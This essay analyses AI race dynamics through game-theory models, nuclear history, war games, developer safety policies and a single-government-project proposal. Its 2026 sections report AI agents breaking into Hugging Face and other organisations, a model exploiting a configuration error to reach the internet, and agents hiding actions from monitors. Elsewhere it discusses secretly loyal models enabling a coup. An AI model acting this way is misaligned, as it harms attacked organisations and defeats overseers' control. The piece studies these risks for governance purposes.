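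The models also give different results for a "warning shot", a serious AI accident that people survive. In the moratorium model, an accident that raised both governments' estimate of C from 1 to 3 would make a joint pause stable, although they would still have to trust each other. In the pre-emption model, the accident would change nothing by itself, but it would hasten deployment if each country thought itself the safer one. It would help only if it led governments to change who bears the losses from a disaster or who shares in the prize.

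The pre-emption paper proposes both changes. A regulator could require each developer to pay a deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2D to make the developer as careful as the two sides would jointly want. That is impossible if D is the loss from global ruin, though a smaller deposit would still help. The other change is to share the prize. In the example with D = 100, the second country would need 37.5% of it, and with D = 1,000 about 48%. Both changes are harder to apply to countries than to companies, because no regulator has the authority to hold deposits from the United States and China or enforce the division between them.

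### When safer technology leads to more risk

If countries avoid racing because it is dangerous, making AI safer could lead them to race. In the moratorium model with equal countries and C = 3, suppose researchers reduced the risk of disaster in a race from 15% to 5% without changing the race's speed. Racing alone would then be worth 0.65, more than the 0.50 from pausing together, so a stable pause would break down and the risk of disaster would rise from zero to 5%. If the countries had been racing anyway, the same research would have cut the risk from 15% to 5%.

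*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies this effect in a race that unfolds over time. In its model, two countries gradually learn how to use a technology. A country that has not yet mastered it can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. If it has learned enough, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster is worse for both countries than losing the race.

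In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one country is ahead. If the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20% each time a country deploys it, both countries can hold off while the gap lasts. Between about 17% and 20%, the follower still waits but the leader deploys the weaker version. Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Once both countries are deploying their most powerful versions, any further safety improvement makes disaster less likely.

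Raising enmity to 0.6 makes the race more dangerous overall, but it also makes safety research more likely to help. Countries that hate losing already deploy dangerous systems, so they have less room to take more risks in response to safety improvements.

Safety breakthroughs probably rarely increase total risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager and several co-authors, in which competition can cancel the whole benefit of a breakthrough. But risk rises above its original level only under restrictive assumptions, which Modeling Cooperation considers "highly unlikely to apply in practice". If developers are already making their systems as powerful as they can, they cannot trade extra safety for extra performance, so a breakthrough makes everyone safer.

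A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the same point about AI today, arguing that the effect requires "meaningful restraint", with people holding back a lot because of safety. The commenter didn't think this was happening. The worry therefore applies mainly to developers who hold systems back and to countries that have agreed to stop. A moratorium could break down because the research done during it had made some progress.

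*Safety Not Guaranteed* also suggests that a country that is falling behind may gamble on a system it barely understands if enmity is high and it has a decent chance of winning with its current capabilities. Catching up makes it more cautious, because it can then get the same performance with less danger. A follower too far behind to win doesn't gamble. So when enmity is high, a moderate gap can be the most dangerous, whereas in the 2013 model with public capabilities, a smaller gap is always at least as dangerous as a larger one.

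A leader might be able to persuade such a follower not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because whichever side broke it would be worse off. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact works only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too large.

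### When information about a rival helps

Governments that want to stop racing together need information about each other, but in the 2013 model such information can make racing more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to that model and found that the danger depends on what they call decisiveness, which is how reliably the country with the higher score wins. If decisiveness is zero, each country is equally likely to win, whatever its score.

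In the main example, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below 6, and riskier when it is above 6. At 6, a country with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. The ranking changes because countries compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut precautions to get ahead when they discover they are close, and this second effect is weaker when luck matters more.

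This overturns only part of the 2013 result. Countries that don't know even their own capability are still at least as safe as those that know their own but not their rival's. The general warning against making capabilities public no longer holds, though the 2013 paper had already limited it to some combinations of skill and enmity. The figure of 6 shouldn't be taken as a guide to real races either. The example uses µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, and for those values the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5% whether capabilities are private or public, so a small change is enough to make one riskier than the other.

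Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with Cold War cases. President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority in the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then hurried. One launch failed in December and another succeeded in January. Public information made a close race more intense. By contrast, South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and its rivals, who couldn't see its progress, didn't race to match it. Argentina and Brazil, which knew they were far behind the nuclear powers, chose not to build a bomb.

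These cases show that the explanations are plausible, but the authors picked them to fit, and each case had other causes too. Argentina and Brazil had far less to fear from the nuclear powers than the Soviet Union did. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the satellite race carried nothing like the shared danger in the model.

They think decisiveness rises as a technology matures, so openness should help early in a race and hurt near the end. The pre-emption paper reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If inspectors can confirm that a rival is years from a working system, a country can take its time. If they report that the rival is nearly finished, the country that is behind may deploy something unsafe before it loses everything. Inspection would therefore be most useful if it started early and came with a promise to share the benefits, so that learning a rival was close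 didn't prompt a rushed deployment.

### What each government would have to believe

The moratorium model can also show how much trust a pause requires. For two equal countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, pausing is the better bet only if a government thinks its rival is likely enough to pause too:

| Cost of disaster | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| C = 2 | 79% |
| C = 3 | 48% |
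| C = 5 | 20% |

The more both governments fear losing control, the less reliable their inspections need to be. At C = 2, a government would need good evidence about its rival's data centres and training runs, while at C = 5 a credible promise might be enough. At C = 1, inspections would not help, because each country would prefer to race even if it were certain the other had stopped.

Governments would need to know whether a rival had stopped, how close it was to finishing, and how soon they would notice if it started again, because a secret restart could win the race before anyone responded. The pre-emption paper suggests monitoring computer hardware and having independent experts audit safety. Hardware is easier to monitor than algorithms, which a country could keep improving on a small scale and then resume from a better position. Racing makes all of this harder because, as *Superintelligence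 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, it encourages secrecy and discourages joint work on safety.

These decisions depend directly on what each government believes about the danger and about its rival's beliefs, not on how great the danger actually is. If the real value of C is 10 but both governments believe it is 1, they will race. If both believe it is 3 but each thinks the other believes it is 1, they will also race, because each expects the other to. A government that fears disaster therefore has to persuade its rival that the danger is real and that its own fear is sincere, not a trick to slow the rival down.

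If only one government is convinced, its restraint achieves little. Suppose one believes C is 10 and the other believes it is 1. The first pauses. The second races, wins 82% of the time, and has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. The overall risk of disaster is about 12%, compared with 15% if both had raced, and the more cautious country has probably lost the race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that governments are becoming more afraid of losing control. Its evidence includes a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, the safety institutes that several governments then founded, and President Biden's 2023 reporting order, which Trump has since revoked. Most of the rest dates from 2023 and 2024, and the polls are of Americans. A joint pause would depend on what a few leaders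 in Washington and Beijing believe, but the paper offers almost no evidence about those in Beijing beyond their government's part in international statements.

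## Evidence that racing changes what developers do

The race models are built on the assumption that competitors take fewer precautions when they are afraid of losing. Real projects have accidents during races, but people also skip precautions when nobody is racing, because precautions take time and money. An accident during a race is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that racing caused it. Competition is more likely to be the cause if the people in charge said at the time that it was why they skipped precautions, or if they became more careful once the pressure was gone. It is less likely if a similar project without a close rival had the same kind of accident.

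### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air, and that the heat released might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division. They worked out informally that the reaction would die down.

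Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, took the danger seriously enough to consider giving up the bomb. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying he would sooner "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending human life. In the race models, this attitude would count as low enmity.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument formally in report LA-602, which they finished in August 1946, thirteen months after the first test. (Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier, unpublished report in 1943.) They compared how fast fusing nitrogen would produce energy with how fast hot electrons would radiate it away. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed values that favoured a catastrophe. Even with those values, the losses exceeded the gains.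 The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but reaching those would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, they expected a further loss of energy to stop the reaction. They still wanted more work done, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

The race with Germany didn't stop the physicists from checking the bomb, and they got the right answer. But the check was weaker because the same people were building the bomb, and because secrecy kept outsiders from reading the argument before the test.

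The same thing happened after the war. In early 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, who admitted he knew little nuclear physics, warned that an underwater test might start fusion in the sea. He thought the case for taking even a tiny risk of this was weak. The test went ahead in July, about three weeks before the date on LA-602. No other country was close to a bomb, so competition is a poor explanation for why the test came first. A secret state project could test first and write up the safety argument later, whether or not it had a rival.

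### The race against a German bomb

Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, but the German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb was too far off to affect the war. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to one. Germany surrendered the following May. Work on the project continued at full speed, and the United States tested a bomb in July and destroyed Hiroshima with another in August.

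Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos on grounds of conscience after learning that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He later recalled that some of those who stayed wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

The false race therefore explains why the project started but not why it continued. A government that builds a weapon for its own use can easily find another purpose for it, as the Americans did in the war with Japan. This gives reason to doubt that accurate information about a rival would end a race, since the Americans had that information and carried on.

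The race to build the atomic bomb didn't necessarily make the Los Alamos physicists careless. The laboratory had two fatal accidents with the same plutonium core, both during experiments done by hand. Harry Daghlian dropped a brick onto the assembly on 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was holding two half-shells apart with a screwdriver when it slipped. The laboratory gave up such experiments only after Slotin's death. The physicists may have learned bad habits in the wartime rush, but it had ended before either man received his fatal dose.

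### Mayak

The Soviet project was behind, and its leaders knew it. Lavrenty Beria, a former head of the secret police, ran it, and everyone who worked for him knew they might be punished if they failed. The plutonium came from Mayak, a secret plant in the Urals whose first reactor started up in June 1948.

In January 1949 corroded tubes forced the managers to shut the reactor down. The Soviet Union had no uranium for a second load, so workers pulled out the radioactive fuel and sorted it for reuse. Many received heavy doses, as did Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, who joined in the sorting. The reactor was running again within about two months, and the country tested its first bomb in August. Competition almost certainly caused this lapse, because the managers could have waited for new uranium but exposed their workers to avoid delaying the bomb.

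From 1949 the works also poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, where villagers drew their drinking water, exposing more than 100,000 people downstream to radiation. In September 1957 the cooling failed on a waste tank and the tank exploded. Fallout covered a strip of land roughly 300 kilometres long, and the authorities moved about 10,000 people away. They didn't admit what had happened until 1989.

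The 1957 explosion is harder to blame on the race. The Soviet Union had had the bomb for eight years by then, so it had had time to repair the cooling system. The United States had a comfortable lead when its plutonium plant at Hanford began operating, yet Hanford too released radioactive iodine over farmland and stored waste in tanks that leaked. The public learned the extent of this only in the 1980s. Nothing at Hanford was as bad as the fuel sorting or the explosion at Mayak, so being behind probably made Mayak worse. But both plants belonged to governments that set the production targets, judged the safety of their own plants and decided what the neighbours could know. A state project racing to build superintelligence would have the same powers unless someone outside it could inspect the work and order it to stop.

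### Simulated races

People can simulate an AI race in games, although they can't rerun history without one. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reviews 43 sessions of the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. A session normally has four teams of two or three people, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or hacking a competitor, and decides what its AI researchers will work on. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and can keep their moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. If a team reaches the most advanced AI in the game, roughly AGI, dice help determine whether that AI is safe.

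In games where all research was public, the companies almost always raced. They told governments that safety was important, but often gave it low priority themselves. Some signed treaties against advancing AI but kept advancing it in secret. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn, so there was no single winner. American companies tended to side with Washington and Chinese ones with Beijing, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

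Governments usually competed by backing companies, but in a large minority of games they raced each other directly. To do this, they often had to nationalise a company, because the companies were so far ahead in research. Players who left negotiations until the end seldom reached an agreement that satisfied both governments, and hasty deals often collapsed and led to cyberattacks or war. Results were best when players recognised the danger early, built trust and agreed on ways to verify what the others were doing.

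This is weak evidence. The three people who ran the games also designed them and wrote the paper. They built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the racing they saw was an expected result of the design. They filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory for much of the rest, and they describe what happened "often" or "usually" without counting. In at least 25 games, most players worked on AI or its governance or were training to, and all five games at conferences took place among effective altruists, who tend to worry about AI already. No group played a version without competitors, and losing the game didn't put anyone's job or country at risk. The games are useful for finding possibilities that planners have missed, such as a military attack by the losing side, but they can't show how likely those possibilities are.

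### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition can lead companies to cut corners even without secrecy or fear of a boss. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* blames pressure to catch up with Airbus for Boeing's decision to hide the limitations of its 737 Max. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Unlike Boeing, two AI developers have announced in advance that competition might affect their precautions.

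The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for testing its models for dangerous abilities and deciding what safeguards they need. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

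The condition about overall risk may be easier to meet than it sounds, because if a competitor already sells a model that can help people build weapons, a second such model may add little to the danger. But the next developer can reason the same way about the second model, and everyone's safeguards could gradually weaken. The promise to keep safeguards "more protective" limits this if OpenAI can tell how good its competitor's safeguards are. OpenAI also promised to acknowledge publicly any use of the clause, so outsiders should at least find out if that happens.

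At about the same time, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Pressure from competitors could explain the shorter reviews, but so could better tools, because the new framework relied partly on automated tests.

Anthropic changed its promises more drastically. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely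 enough to prepare for.

The new promises cover "highly capable" models, which means roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. What Anthropic promises depends on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
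| All competitors that have or will soon have such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| It has no clear lead and a competitor is careless | Nothing specific |

The promise to use a lead for safety lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic doesn't say how long a significant lead is. The median lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been about seven weeks, so the company would rarely have clear evidence that nobody else was about to catch up. The fourth situation is the most likely in a close race, and the old commitment would have mattered most there. These clauses matter now if Cotra is right that Anthropic has already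 passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

The company gave competition as its reason, which makes this some of the clearest evidence that racing changes what developers are willing to promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives another reason, which is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. But a pause would set Anthropic back largely because competitors would use the time to get ahead, so this reason is partly about competition too.

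Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had said it might drop commitments that others didn't share. He admitted that the company had let people believe it was binding itself to pause. In April Anthropic also said explicitly that it was still free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. A developer that may pause still reassures its competitors less than one that is required to. But a promise to match careful competitors gives them some reason to be careful, which an unconditional promise wouldn't. Anthropic kept an appendix of commitments about competitors in the version that took effect in July.

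### Speed and alignment at the Pentagon

In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, told its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means making an AI system behave as people intend, but the strategy doesn't define the word or estimate either risk.

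Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He required project leaders to report monthly on how fast they deploy AI, but asked for no comparable report on its reliability. He also wanted contracts to allow "any lawful use" of AI, which contributed to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

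Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes the strategy as the third of its kind in four years, so the Pentagon had been trying to speed up AI for some time. The Decoder reports that a Navy strategy also adopted the same trade-off, and that daily users of the military's main AI platform rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026.

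Hegseth justified all this by describing military AI as a race, so competition almost certainly influenced the policy. But the strategy concerns the use of models that companies have already built and tested. Much of that use is office work, where an imperfect model may do little damage, though one project covers everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". An official who is willing to use an unreliable assistant might still refuse to start an unsafe intelligence explosion. The strategy does weaken the assumption that managers used to handling dangerous weapons would make a military project more careful than a private one.

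### The pauses of 2026

Some AI companies did stop in 2026, despite the competition. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Early results suggested that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework.

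Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment. This form of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Tighter security had caused "significant costs and delays" to its research, and the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary and can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

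Sam Altman explained that capabilities had been advancing much faster, and that OpenAI had committed to step in if they outran its ability to keep models safe. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* adds that he called for common standards across the industry. He may have wanted them because Meta was speeding up while OpenAI slowed down, as the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests.

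On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. Outside evaluators later disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

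OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. A company that cared only about staying ahead would probably have released the model, since it had already paid for most of the development.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on 12 September for companies to slow down so that safety work could keep pace. He wanted companies to bring in outside reviewers, then shared standards among democratic countries, and eventually a global agreement. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him within days.

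On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei acted alone and postponed pretraining of the company's next flagship model from November to January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of training. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving over 100 more employees. It had also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for some of the delay.

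Amodei still considered a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted Congress to slow the process down. UA.News describes a proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a developer couldn't use a much stronger new model to improve its successors. For the first 14 days after training, it couldn't use any new model for capabilities research. Safety work could continue. These rules would directly slow an intelligence explosion, because each generation of models would have to wait before helping to build the next, however fast AI researchers worked.

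A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers could raise the limit in steps, after proving they had reliable safeguards for the next level. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text, although OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that laboratories calculate this differently. Neither man said what should happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

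### Why they stopped

Incidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's pauses in August and September. Each pause followed a breach and gave the company time to deal with the weakness behind it. Concern about liability may also have contributed, because OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered damage could sue. The companies haven't said how much liability influenced them.

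Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. But in July the company had reported that a review of 141,000 test runs showed its models had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google disclosed similar break-ins soon afterwards, Google only after a newspaper asked. After so many incidents in a few months, Anthropic could reasonably fear that a stronger model would do something worse.

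Whether racing caused the incidents themselves is less clear. Several companies blamed mistakes in setting up tests, which people can make without any competitor. But OpenAI found that it needed major engineering work to secure systems in which it was already training powerful models. It could have done that work first, though this would have delayed the model. Competition is a plausible reason it didn't, but the company may simply have misjudged what its agents could do.

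Public pressure was growing too. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and the Democrats who won Congress in November were eager to investigate the industry. A company that expects regulation has an interest in appearing responsible while legislators write the rules. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get regulation that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this explanation, arguing that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and privately, and lose influence once the public takes an interest.

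Developers could also have a financial reason to slow down, since each new generation of models costs more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay, eleven days after the company listed. But a broker recommended the shares and an index provider added them that same day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry should slow down, but he also has a financial interest, because Nvidia sells the chips.

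A developer can spend a few weeks on safety without falling far behind in a race, particularly if its main competitor has just done the same. One of OpenAI's two training pauses lasted two weeks and the other was shorter, while Anthropic's planned delay is about as long as the median lead. Both companies also kept doing smaller-scale work. Anthropic's delay still went beyond anything its policy clearly required, so the company took a real precaution in November despite its weaker promise in February.

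The companies say they need help to go further. OpenAI's researchers want common rules because more careful companies would otherwise lose to those that ignore the risks. A private agreement to slow down might count as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be legal. The government could remove that obstacle, but Homeland Security News Wire reports that Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China.

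Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if security hasn't improved enough by January. Extending it while a competitor pulled ahead would be much stronger evidence of restraint than any pause so far.

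## Whether one government project would be safer

A developer that paused for months could lose its place to a competitor, so Amodei and Altman want rules that bind everyone. Merging the leading American companies into one government project would go further, because only foreign competitors would remain. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, compares this arrangement with several separate projects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It thinks a merger would probably do more harm than good, though it says the question is very unclear. It also says nobody should feel confident that a merger would be good.

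### What a merger could improve

Merging American companies into one government project would end the race between them, and fewer competitors usually means less pressure to cut corners. If the project had measured the country's lead over China correctly, it could also use that whole lead for safety work. That would give it seven or eight months, compared with the few weeks that usually separate American companies.

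Each separate project also adds a chance of losing control of a system. If five companies each had an independent 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23%. The companies use similar methods and would probably share some failures, which would lower that figure. A merged project with all their chips might be more dangerous than any one of them.

Forethought expects only a modest gain from ending the domestic race. Teams inside one project may still compete with each other, and a government could regulate separate companies instead of merging them. Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful. They look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to look more responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

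That last condition is hard to meet in the case that matters most, when a company uses a model only for its own research. Customers can't see how well the company controls such a model, although they do notice when a chatbot gives a bad answer.

A single government project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling the companies' chips would speed up American research and lengthen the lead, and the project could use the extra months for safety work later. But China might merge its own developers in response. Suppose complete safety takes 12 months of work, so that a seven-month lead covers 58% of it. If the American merger adds three months, the ten-month lead covers 83%. If China then gains back five months, the remaining five-month lead covers only 42%, less than before the American companies merged.

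Forethought lists other things that could slow the American project, including bureaucracy, a shortage of new ideas, and a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that cuts off the project's supply of chips. Politics might also stop the project from using its lead to slow down. A president who had merged the industry to beat China would find it hard to announce a six-month pause, even if the project was far ahead.

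A single project could be more or less secure than several. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and closer help from the intelligence agencies. But a very large project would also have more staff and buildings, which give thieves more ways in, and foreign spies would attack such a valuable target earlier and harder. Forethought concludes that a merger would do more to keep models away from criminals and weaker states than from China. It also thinks the government could protect several companies well enough.

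### Power, secrecy and mistakes

Forethought's main objection is that a merger would concentrate power. Companies now compete to sell their models, so customers around the world can use AI that is close to the best. A project without competitors could keep its best systems to itself, leaving everyone else with much weaker tools. The project would also work closely with the government, so much of the power over it could end up with one person, the president.

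The worst case is a coup. Someone in charge of the project might secretly train its models to be loyal to him, and few independent experts would be able to find out. If those models could do the work of soldiers and officials, he would also need fewer people to cooperate.

Congress could try to prevent this by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in media companies, and by requiring it to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Forethought doubts that such limits would last. Once somebody changed the policy, a monopoly could withhold its models without losing customers to competitors. Forethought has also not seen a convincing answer to what would "stop a centralized project from ignoring the checks and balances" once it was that powerful.

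This objection is weaker if power would become concentrated anyway. A private company that pulled far ahead during an intelligence explosion could also keep its models to itself, and voters couldn't remove its chief executive. Forethought suggests requiring the leading company to sell competitors the weights of older models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. The requirement would limit how far ahead any company could get.

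Secrecy would also deprive the project of outside critics. Before the test, nobody outside the Manhattan Project could check that a bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. By contrast, outside evaluators found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring in 2026.

If each group of researchers has an even chance of missing a flaw in a safety method, five groups working independently will all miss it only about 3% of the time. The benefit of having five companies is smaller than this because they don't show each other their unreleased models. But they do publish some of their safety methods, which a classified project might be unable to do.

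The US government found a partial answer to this problem in nuclear weapons research. In 1952 it opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, after Edward Teller and others complained that Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The two laboratories competed for work and eventually reviewed each other's designs. A government could own two AI laboratories in the same way. It would get a second opinion on safety but bring back some of the racing that it had merged the companies to stop.

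### Designing a safer project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to reduce the danger if the government goes ahead with a merger. She takes no position on whether it should. After interviewing experts on AI safety and governance, she proposed seven features:

| Feature | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical staff have clear duties and protected channels for reporting risks to the project's leaders |
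| Pause protocols | Staff or leaders can halt work in an emergency, and the project must show that a system is safe before starting the next stage |
| Board oversight | Technical experts, with authority from Congress, can block new training runs or wider permissions for AI systems |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Internal auditors check precautions, and a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint |
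| Geopolitics division | Specialists follow rival projects and plan for theft, military threats and attempts to seize power from inside |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check whether countries are keeping a future treaty, such as controls built into AI chips |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI researchers may do, and oversight increases as they speed up the work |

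The reporting rules are meant to catch both gradual and sudden dangers. Staff would report at regular intervals (perhaps every three months), whenever effective computing power had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, companies already had rules tied to growth in effective computing power. OpenAI's called for new tests each time it doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. She wants staff to report an ability well before it becomes dangerous enough to require a pause, so that leaders have time to act.

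For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who thought a decision was unsafe could have a representative argue their case, so they could stay anonymous. Somebody would then have to resolve the complaint, not just record it.

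Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project's leaders to be willing to give up on building AGI quickly if they find they can't do it safely. She says they should decide early what they would do with a decisive advantage. She thinks they would have to use it without violence, leave rival countries their sovereignty, and avoid provoking retaliation. She admits this may be impossible, and says that in that case they should turn to diplomacy.

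The safety of a single government project would depend mostly on whether the board would refuse a training run that the president wanted. It might not dare to, because the president would probably choose its members and Congress might take away its powers after news of a Chinese breakthrough. Hegseth set up the Pentagon's existing AI board for the opposite purpose, to waive requirements that slow projects down.

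Several of these features don't require a merger. Congress could give an independent board power over private companies' training runs, and Forethought suggests something similar for governing several projects. It also describes a limited merger, in which the government project would do only pretraining and safety testing, and private companies would adapt and sell the resulting models. Forethought thinks choosing between one project and several matters less than getting a good version of whichever is chosen.

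### Why a bid for monopoly could defeat itself

Safety features would do little to reassure a foreign government that feared the project would succeed. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would threaten to sabotage the project. They reason that if the United States lost control of a superintelligence, China would be in danger along with everyone else. If the United States kept control, it could use the system to dominate China. China would therefore have reason to stop an American project either way, and the United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one.

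They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could range from a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run to a physical attack on a data centre. They think the AI superpowers are already in this position and that it could be stable if governments state in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside the centres.

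In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. A government would accept the cost and danger of a race if it expected superintelligence to bring decisive power. But if it is right, its rivals have a strong reason to use force before it finishes, its researchers may lose control of the system, and its leaders may use the system to escape democratic limits.

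A government might also start a project only to avoid being dominated by somebody else. Katzke and Futerman's argument still applies in that case, because a defensive project would build the same system as one meant for conquest, and its rivals couldn't easily tell which it was.

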